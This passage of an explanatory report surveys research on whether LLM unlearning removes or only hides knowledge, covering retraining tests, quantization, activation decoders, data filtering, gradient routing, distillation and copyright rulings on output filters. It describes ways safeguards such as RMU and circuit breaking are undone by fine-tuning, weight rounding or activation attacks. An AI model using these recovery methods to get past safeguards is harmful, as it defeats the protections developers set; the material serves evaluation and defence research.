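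In each dataset, T had 628 items and V had 157. Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget text with ordinary training on the retain text. They wrote the facts as plain sentences for unlearning and as four-option questions for RTT and the final test. They limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than 5%.

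For the three datasets of pretrained facts, RTT restored accuracy on V to at least 88% of the original model's. Accuracy on V after RTT remained high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain questions to 25%. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why the methods failed to remove these facts.

In one experiment, RTT recovered birthdays from a model that hid some people's birthdays but not others', so it can undo more than a general habit such as avoiding all birthdays. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. The first half did not change during unlearning, so the information must still have been there. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and stayed at 82% on the others. RTT then raised accuracy on the birthdays to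 forget to 83%.

### The recovery rate and guessing

The 88% is a *recovery rate*:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT)

Both models go through RTT, so any benefit from practising the question format affects both.

Suppose the original model scores 70% after RTT and the unlearned model scores 63%. The recovery rate is 63/70, or 90%. If a method had removed all the knowledge being tested, the model would guess, get about a quarter of the four-option questions right, and have a recovery rate of about 25/70, or 36%. The recovery rate wouldn't be zero because the formula does not correct for guessing.

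Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies fixes this. The first model's rate becomes (63 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 84%, and the guessing model's becomes zero. The correction barely changes high rates, so the main finding stands, but low rates are much easier to misread.

### Facts learned in fine-tuning

For the random birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods.

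That may mean almost no recovery. Deeb and Roger also ran RTT on a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, slightly above chance, probably because it is the best of many runs. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, this model's recovery rate would be about 32%. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers may therefore have removed most of the birthdays, or RTT may have failed to recover them.

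Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. This is plausible, since a well-known fact appears many times and in many contexts in pretraining data, while a made-up birthday appears only in one short list. They tested only one fine-tuned dataset. If the pattern is general, tests on TOFU's fictional authors, which models learn about through fine-tuning, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for real people.

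The pretrained facts may also be less independent than the birthdays. Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975, just after Franco died, so a model that had lost the year he became king could work it out from the year of Franco's death. This effect is hard to measure because the control would be a model pretrained on everything except the tested facts. Inference probably can't explain recovery to nearly the original level across three very different datasets, but it may account for part of it. The RMU result on random birthdays avoids this problem, so it is the paper's cleanest evidence that an unlearning method hid facts without removing them.

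Small flaws in a dataset can change the outcome. An early version of Random Birthdays accidentally listed a few names more than once, with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and RTT no longer recovered most of the birthdays after gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

### How fast a model relearns

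An older test trains the model on the forgotten facts and measures how quickly it learns them. Fast learning suggests that some of the knowledge remained. But any model will learn the facts eventually, and Deeb and Roger object that the number of training steps means little without a reliable baseline. *BLADE* (2026), for example, introduces an unlearning method that leaked almost nothing on the smallest TOFU forget set but did worse after one pass of training on the forget set. The model may have recovered knowledge it still held, or it may have learned the facts anew.

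In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean and, as a baseline, a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new, randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same reference model learned Korean at about the reference model's pace. The results were similar when the skill to forget was multiplication and division.

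This is strong evidence that matching a retrained model's outputs is not enough, because the outputs here matched about as well as can be expected from an unlearning method. But the models were small and the skills very broad, so the size of the effect may differ for a single fact or book.

Relearning speed can mislead if one model starts ahead. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compared a model that had partly forgotten some facts with a control, and the first model's head start was larger than its advantage in early gains. Its estimated advantage for facts with no measurable head start was still positive, although that estimate may extrapolate beyond the data.

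Some researchers now design methods to slow relearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method whose models relearned TOFU facts more slowly than those from rival methods, but still fell short of a retrained model. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes measuring unlearning by the delay in relearning, and presents a method that lengthens this delay. But a method could score well merely by making the model hard to train. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which aims to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wider search of training settings, they reached the same accuracy as when fine-tuning the original model.

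### Rounding the weights

Companies often *quantize* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can bring back knowledge the model was trained to forget. When they tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits.

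For N bits, quantization rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With four bits, the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With eight bits, the step is 0.00625, so the two values remain distinct.

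Unlearning methods usually make small changes to the weights to avoid damaging the model. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that when a change is less than half a rounding step, the old and new weights often round to the same value. If this happens to most of the weights, the rounded model is close to a rounded copy of the original.

Rounding adds no training text, so it can't have taught the model the answers. A large recovery is therefore unusually convincing evidence that the model still had the knowledge. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report an average increase from about 13% to 54% on news articles. With one version of gradient ascent, rounding raised the score on knowledge to forget from 27.1 to 50.9, and the score on knowledge to keep from 23.1 to 45.8. Rounding seems to have undone the unlearning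 as a whole, including its side effects.

Newer methods often do better on this test. Wang and colleagues' method reduced the 50.9 to 33.0, but the model also lost some of the knowledge it should keep. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at four or eight bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the model regained about nine points of knowledge on news articles and none on books. But passing is much weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than failing is that it remains, because a method can pass simply by moving the weights further than the rounding step, and a change that large can still leave a fact hidden in the model.

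### Reading the activations

Researchers can also look for an answer in a model's activations, before the output. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate decoder on each layer of several unlearned models. One news question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at a late layer produced the right year, 2005.

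A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the last hidden layer produces two numbers, a and b, and the final step uses only a to choose the next word. If b encodes the year, the output reveals nothing about it, but a decoder that reads b can recover it. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a general version. Let S be the meaning of the answer, C the text so far and Z the next token. Then

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S),

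where μ_S is the average signal about S along some direction in the activations and ε measures how strongly the final step responds to that direction. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about S, however strong the signal. The theorem shows that this kind of hiding is possible, but only experiments can show whether unlearning causes it.

For nearly every unlearning method, more information could be recovered from the hidden layers than from the outputs. However, the decoders were trained on 80% of the forget questions and tested on the rest, so a decoder could learn about a TOFU author from some questions and use that to answer others. Comparing the unlearned models with a retrained model would show how much a decoder can achieve this way, but the published results compare them with the original model instead.

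A probe may find nothing because it is too weak. RMU seemed to work when its creators tested it with linear probes, which can detect only simple patterns, but the decoders used by Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered much more information.

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that unlearning can remove knowledge from a model. The researchers passed activations from intermediate layers through the model's own output step to see which answer those activations made most likely. After unlearning at chosen layers, recall of the targeted facts was 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi, with little loss of other knowledge. When the researchers edited a late layer instead, the facts remained readable. This way of reading activations is simple, however, and could miss information in another form.

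### Comparison with retrained models

If a retrained reference model is available, researchers can compare its activations with those of the unlearned model. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers meant to forget one class of image. Yong et al. trained ten reference models to measure the normal variation, because two models trained on the same data never have identical activations.

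Their measure, centred kernel alignment, scores from 0 to 1 how closely two models agree on which images are similar. On images of the forgotten class, another retrained model averaged 0.800 against the ten references. A model unlearned with a method called SCRUB scored 0.517, although it recognized none of those images and was 99% accurate on the rest. The original model, before any unlearning, scored 0.580.

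SCRUB therefore produced the right outputs without making the activations more like those of a retrained model. This alone does not show that knowledge remained, because damage also makes a model differ from a retrained one. Another method, Amnesiac, scored only 0.087, which more likely reflects disruption than stored memories. Yong and colleagues also retrained the unlearned classifiers on a few images of the forgotten class and found that the mismatch in activations was associated with a risk of recovering that class. They do not treat a model's falling within the normal range as proof of forgetting.

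Studies of other kinds of models have found similar results. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) examined 170 unlearned models that handle images and text. In 132 of them, unlearning brought the test scores closer to a retrained model's, but not by moving the activations closer to that model's. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning barely changed language models' distance from the state they were in before they learned the facts.

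### Why hiding comes first

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied a model trained on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand into any of six equivalent sequences. They then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six. The model soon stopped producing the other three, but it still interpreted them correctly when they appeared in a prompt. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

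When the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times smaller, the model took about ten times as long to stop producing the sequences but about a hundred times as long to lose its internal representation of them. Unlearning methods generally use small learning rates and short training, so they may end long after a model stops producing the targeted material but well before it loses its representation of that material. Luo and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning, but they saw a similar delay in a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language.

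Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why retraining works so quickly. Activations vary a lot along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along the dominant directions, and retraining on related facts pushes them back. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

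1 − exp(−cσ²t),

where σ² is the variance along a direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, retraining that reverses 95% of the change along the first reverses only 3% along the second.

### Methods that lower recovery

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method, MCU, that concentrates unlearning on the minor directions. They tested it with RTT on Llama 3.1 8B. The best combination joined MCU with two earlier techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR:

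| Questions | Original model | RMU | RMU after RTT | Best combination | Best combination after RTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The combination stayed fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing, and general knowledge barely suffered. These are much better results than Deeb and Roger found for any method on pretrained facts. The correction for guessing matters here. On computer security, 31.6% is 55% of the original accuracy, which sounds like substantial recovery. After subtracting 25 points from both, it is about 20%. (Both figures are approximate, because the original model did not go through RTT.)

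On computer security, CIR lowered accuracy after RTT more than MCU did. Accuracy was 55.8% with MLP Breaking alone, 52.0% with MCU added, 37.2% with CIR added instead, and 31.6% with both added. Xiao and colleagues leave rounding and disguised prompts for later work.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model to resist their own decoders, a method they call PARS. On news articles, retraining brought word-for-word recall back to 26.8 on their scale with PARS, compared with 41.3 with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning. Recall of facts returned to 45.3 with PARS and 50.1 with SAM. The paper describes these differences as reductions of 61% and 19%, but the scores in its table give 35% and 10%. On TOFU, PARS did no better than NPO after retraining.

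Lee and colleagues took a more drastic approach. They applied ordinary unlearning, then trained a new network with random weights to imitate the result. The new network learned the desired behaviour but relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly, in some cases at nearly the rate of a model that had never had it. Training a whole new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

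θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise, β is the size of the noise and α is how much of the old network to replace. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the undamaged one. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. The rationale is that the damage destroys part of the stored information, and the training restores only what shows in the undamaged model's outputs.

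### When recovery and failure mislead

Recovery does not show that knowledge was present if the model could have learned or guessed the test answers from the retraining facts. Retraining can also raise scores by repairing general damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model so badly damaged by gradient ascent that its accuracy on general questions was 26%. Retraining raised its score on the forget questions by about 17 points, but also raised its general accuracy to 55%. The study concludes that retraining had partly repaired a broken model rather than restored the targeted knowledge.

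A retrained model is a useful control here too. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to restore a forgotten class in image classifiers without real images. They generated random activations, labelled the ones the classifier was least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrained only the final layer. Several unlearned models recognized the class again. But features learned from other pictures can also help a model separate a class it has never seen, so they subtracted the score of a matched model retrained without the class. Only some of the unlearning methods showed more recovery than this control.

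Retraining may fail to recover knowledge only because the researcher chose poor settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the retraining procedure on TOFU. With one common training algorithm, SGD, no model recovered anything, and with another, Adafactor, every model lost its general abilities. The paper sensibly excludes such settings, because a procedure that recovers nothing from any model can't show that one of them is robust.

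The result of a retraining test also depends on the text used for retraining. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten TOFU authors, then retrained it either on other questions about those authors or on full-name questions about different authors. They then tested whether it could give the forgotten authors' full names. The second set worked much better, although it contained none of those names. One question in the first set stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which nearly answers the test question about an author born there. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered nothing, while the second restored names within a few updates. A researcher who had tried only the first set would have wrongly concluded that the names were gone.

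Yoon and colleagues think the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their topic. They also found that an earlier benchmark had given larger retraining sets more training steps and measured recovery at a fixed point, which could miss a peak. With equal training, meaningless filler text recovered *Harry Potter* answers about as well as text on the subject. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), however, recovered nothing with unrelated text but everything with a few relevant examples, so no one kind of text works reliably for every model.

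Yoon and colleagues found that rewriting the forget questions in varied forms before unlearning strongly reduced recovery. The unlearning may have been more thorough, or it may have hidden the names in a way that retraining on one sentence pattern no longer reversed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge a similar limit to RTT. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might expose the facts in T and leave those in V hidden. RTT also can't test for a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others.

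## Models trained without the material

A developer who never trains a model on certain material doesn't have to ask whether unlearning removed it or hid it. But the developer has to find that material among hundreds of millions of documents, and the cheapest way is to search for a list of words. Word lists make poor guardrails for conversations, as ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" showed, but they have worked much better for filtering training data.

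### Filtering 410 million documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. Each model processed 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and worked instructions. The filtered models were supposed to know as little as possible about the biology in WMDP, whose questions are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

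To make the blocklist, the researchers had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers on the subject. They then had it check whether each term was relevant on its own, and dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms.

The strong filter deletes every document that contains two or more of them. It removed 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage. The weak filter treats the web documents the same way, but in the final stage it passes flagged documents to a classifier and deletes only those that score above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It removed 4.96% of the final-stage documents. The filtered models saw some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Even the most elaborate filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

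On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of those on the subject, but only 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share is probably much lower for ordinary web text, because more than a third of the test documents were on the subject. Another version of the filter used a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 to check the flagged web documents, and deleted only 0.94% of all web documents, about one in nine of those flagged. Even the weak filter removed an article about a basketball tournament cancelled during the Covid-19 pandemic and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

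### Scores without the shortcuts

The answers to WMDP's four-option questions can often be guessed from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models scored 50 to 55% when they saw the options without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, which left 868.

The researchers also used a test that never shows the model the answer options together. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The researchers left out questions with options such as "all of the above" because they don't work in this format.

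| Training data | Multiple choice, shortcuts removed | Answers scored separately | General exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Both filtered models scored close to that when the program scored the answers separately, and about 35% on multiple choice. The higher score may not reflect any knowledge of the subject. The researchers removed only the questions that all three guessing models got right, and their figures imply that the best of the three would still get about 34% of the remaining questions right without seeing them. The comparison is rough because that model is ten times as large as the filtered models.

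The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter had removed practice questions. To check, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 general multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the biology questions, so the gap between them remained.

A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model didn't know much either. It scored only 11 to 18 points above chance, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment shows that filtering can prevent a weak model from learning a modest amount, but not how much a stronger model would learn from the same filtered text.

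### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a safeguard added after pretraining. Developers train small additions to the network that turn activations for forbidden text away from their original direction and leave other activations unchanged. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse when the program scored each answer separately.

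O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's collection of papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far longer than models with post-training safeguards. The researchers put the advantage at more than a factor of ten, though they plot the scores after fine-tuning without listing them.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles gives clearer evidence about what the weights contained. It quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. Since the articles were not about the subject, the models protected by circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along, while the filtered models apparently had little to recover.

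Fine-tuning on the WMDP papers, by contrast, teaches the model the subject, so the result of that attack is better read as a measure of how much teaching a filtered model needs. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training documents to be harder to obtain than the computing power, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

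One attack, which altered the filtered models' activations directly, did raise their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores for separate answers. The researchers suspect that it improved the models' guessing rather than their knowledge of biology.

Filtering seems to suit knowledge better than behaviour. The researchers also tested two small models from another team, one of them trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. That model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and examples in the prompt misled it more easily. The researchers suggest that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a model can pick up a style or a willingness to comply from almost any of them. If so, filtering supports claims about which facts a model knows, but developers still need other methods to change its tendencies.

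### Why a crude list is enough

Suppose the operator in the Ida Marrow example trains a new model and deletes every document that contains at least two of the terms "Ida Marrow", "The Salt Clerk" and "Low Water". A biography that mostly calls her "Marrow" will almost certainly contain two of them. A match report about the goalkeeper contains only one, so it stays. A training filter can use evidence from a whole document, while the chat filter had only a single sentence.

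False alarms also do less harm when filtering training data than in a chat, where they leave someone without an answer. Deleting a harmless web page usually affects the model very little, because other pages contain much the same information. Across four general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the strongly filtered model 55.5% and the weakly filtered one 57.9%. These averages could still hide losses in subjects close to the one removed.

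After a filter removes most training documents on a subject, one that it misses adds only a little to what the model sees, whereas a missed chat answer gives the user exactly what the operator wanted to withhold. Chat users can also keep rewording a question until something works, while nobody wrote the training documents to get past the filter.

These advantages apply more to a broad subject than to a single fact. A list of novels might include the line "Marrow, *The Salt Clerk*, 1987", which contains only one of the three terms. If many websites copy the list, the new model could learn the date from them. It could learn passages from a famous, much-quoted novel in the same way. The biology results therefore don't show that a word list can keep a particular name or passage out of a model.

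### Filtering words inside documents

Useful knowledge can also survive in fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases. They therefore filtered individual tokens to try to remove medical knowledge but keep biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

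In this method, a small classifier labels each token as medical or not, based on the words before and after it. The training program then either skips the medical tokens when it updates the weights or replaces them with a placeholder. The rest of the document stays in the training data.

They measured the effect as a slowdown in learning:

slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

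After token replacement, the largest model took more than 7,000 times the compute that an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same level on medical text. After deletion of whole documents, it took about 30 times as much. Both figures grew with the size of the model.

The advantage over unlearning was smaller when the researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the model trained on text with replaced tokens needed 13 times as much medical text as a model unlearned with RMU. The model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much, far less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two studies used different subjects, safeguards and measures.

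A model ignorant of a subject might not recognize questions it should refuse, but the filtering method affected how well models learned to do this. After the same refusal training, the model trained on text with replaced tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

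Nobody knows whether these results hold for the largest models. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. They studied filters that select text for quality, but the same ability might let a large model learn a forbidden subject from the few documents a safety filter misses. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend they measured could reverse at larger sizes.

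They also found that a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting any text that looks even slightly suspicious, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Deleting more text on the subject also doesn't fully solve the problem, because some text that isn't about medicine still makes a model better at it. A model might work out part of a missing subject from related subjects.

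Developers publish little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned removing harmful text from their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training.

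### Answers supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if the user provides it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. In the open-book version, the prompt included the abstract. The filtered models did well on this version because they could read and reason as well as before.

Circuit breaking lowered the open-book scores, because it interferes with how a model processes the subject wherever the text comes from. It also made filtered models more resistant to altered activations and to prompts with worked examples. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts, every defence they tested failed, including the combinations. Presumably the fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstracts supplied what the filter had removed.

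How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. The researchers note that a person who can find a text with a search tool could also read it, so the model may not help much more. A company that keeps its weights private could use this property deliberately, by giving a filtered model access to a specialist database only when it serves trusted users.

### Parts that developers can remove

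With filtering, a company has to train two models if it wants one with a body of knowledge and one without it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which part of a network learns from which data, so that a developer can later remove the part that learned particular material. Training normally uses a gradient to determine how much to change each weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, depending on the text.

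Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering*. For example, in a network with one ordinary weight and one removable weight, a page about Ida Marrow might normally change them by 0.03 and 0.05. If the page is labelled for removal, the program changes only the removable weight, by 0.05. On text labelled as ordinary, it sets the removable weight to zero, so the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets that weight to zero permanently.

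The method is useful mainly when the labels are incomplete. In one test, researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, then removed the part meant to hold Spanish. Afterwards, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained with 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the removable part has begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part too. A filter that relied on the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data, and the model would have learned Spanish from them.

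They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring its biology knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology, compared with 85 to 92 million for filtered models and 13 million after RMU. The method made training on everything else about 5% less efficient. The model had 254 million weights, too few for a meaningful test on WMDP.

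Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled a related design to five billion weights. Each layer has a core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here h is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if the operator switches that module on and 0 if not. One training run can therefore replace several filtered models, and the results stayed close to those of the filtered models as model size increased. The researchers tested whether removed abilities would return with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect partial recovery with much more. Anyone who publishes such a model must leave the restricted modules out of the download, since a user who has them can switch them on.

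These methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge within existing models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They added new experts, trained the model so that text on the restricted subject mainly used and changed those experts, and then removed them. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5, this method followed by RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4% and general exam scores from 82.4% to 77.2%.

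After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the biology questions rose to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for a model treated only with RMU. The comparison is biased towards the new method because Jin and colleagues restored the removable experts before fine-tuning and removed them again afterwards. Anything the model relearned could collect in those experts and be removed with them. Someone who downloads the finished model would fine-tune it without those experts, and the experiment didn't test that case.

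Removing the experts also had only a partial effect on another model, Intern-S2. It reduced accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU treatment brought accuracy down to 29.6%. Fine-tuning then raised it back to 55.0%. Retraining tests have repeatedly recovered knowledge that RMU was supposed to remove, so the remaining weights probably still held much of Intern-S2's knowledge of biology.

### Teaching a fresh network

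Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate an existing one, is another way to avoid labelling all the training data. Lee and colleagues distilled unlearned models into new networks, which resisted relearning much better than the originals.

In effect, the unlearned model acts as the filter, because the model trained to imitate it learns only what its outputs show. The developer needs labelled examples only for the original unlearning, and in these experiments they amounted to about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The imitation training can use unlabelled text.

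The result depends on how good the first model is. One test was meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. One unlearning method left a model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another method, RMU, left 62% and 6.8%, and the network that learned from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

Lee and colleagues also tested their lower-compute variant, which damages an unlearned model and repairs it by imitation, on Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights. It slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge but lowered general exam scores by about 5%, and other methods achieved a similar balance. The researchers attribute this result to the short repair stage, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. A full repair would take far more compute, but companies already distil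 large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the large model first would add little compute to that process.

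## What courts and regulators accept as prevention or removal

The law partly determines whether a developer has to train a new model without certain material. A good filter may satisfy legal duties about what reaches the public, but other duties concern what the developer keeps, which a filter doesn't change.

Court findings also differ from experimental evidence because judges decide on what the parties prove, concede or fail to dispute. A ruling can therefore rest on an assumption about a model's weights that nobody tested.

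### Filters and fair use in California

American copyright law permits some copying without permission as *fair use*. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Anthropic and Meta both copied whole books to train their models and relied on this defence in cases decided in June 2025.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (Northern District of California, 2025), three authors sued Anthropic and argued that training had compressed their books into the weights of the models behind Claude. Judge William Alsup assumed that this was true and that the models could have recited the books almost word for word, but he still found that the training was fair use. Anthropic had placed software between the models and their users to filter questions and answers, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing copy had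 reached a user. Alsup compared this filtering to the limits Google set on how much of a book one person could read through its book search.

Alsup in effect accepted the system-output claim while assuming that the capability claim was false. The lack of copied output helped Anthropic on two of the four fair use factors, the amount taken and the effect on the market. He judged the amount mainly by what the public could see, and he found that the training copies would not displace sales of the authors' books in any way that copyright law counts.

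Nobody had to prove that the filter worked, because the plaintiffs had not claimed that it failed. About two months after the ruling, researchers began the tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. That book was not part of the lawsuit, but Alsup had written that infringing outputs would make "a different case". The law firm Wiggin and Dana notes in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the plaintiffs did not challenge the text the model produces before filtering, so the ruling leaves open whether that text is legal.

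The filter did not help Anthropic against the plaintiffs' other main claim, which concerned the more than seven million pirated books it had downloaded and kept in a permanent library. Alsup held that downloading and keeping them was not fair use, regardless of what Claude's users could see.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against thirteen authors in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta said it had trained its Llama models not to repeat their training text, so this guardrail was in the weights. According to Legal Newsline, Chhabria found that even prompts designed to extract training text produced no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Finnegan, another law firm, explains that he therefore rejected the argument that Llama could replace sales of the books by reproducing their text. He was more receptive to the argument that AI-written books could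 flood the market, but found that the authors had offered too little evidence for it.

The 50-word limit was found using particular books and prompts. A novelist whose book Llama 3.1 70B had memorized completely could present very different evidence. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quotes Chhabria as writing that the ruling established only that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and failed to support the right one, not that Meta's use was lawful.

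Both judges in these rulings relied on the absence of substantial copied output, but neither set a standard for how well a safeguard must work or considered what a customer could do by fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues, who recovered books by fine-tuning models on other novels, therefore overstate the rulings when they argue that the courts made fair use depend on adequate safeguards and that their results undermine this key premise. The results would be more useful to a new plaintiff whose book is among those the models recited at length.

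The US Copyright Office took a similar view of guardrails in its May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training, which does not bind the courts. It concluded that the amount of copying may count less heavily against a developer that effectively limits the output of protected text. The Office considered model weights separately, and in its view copying them may infringe if the model has memorized substantial protected expression.

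### Nine song lyrics in Munich

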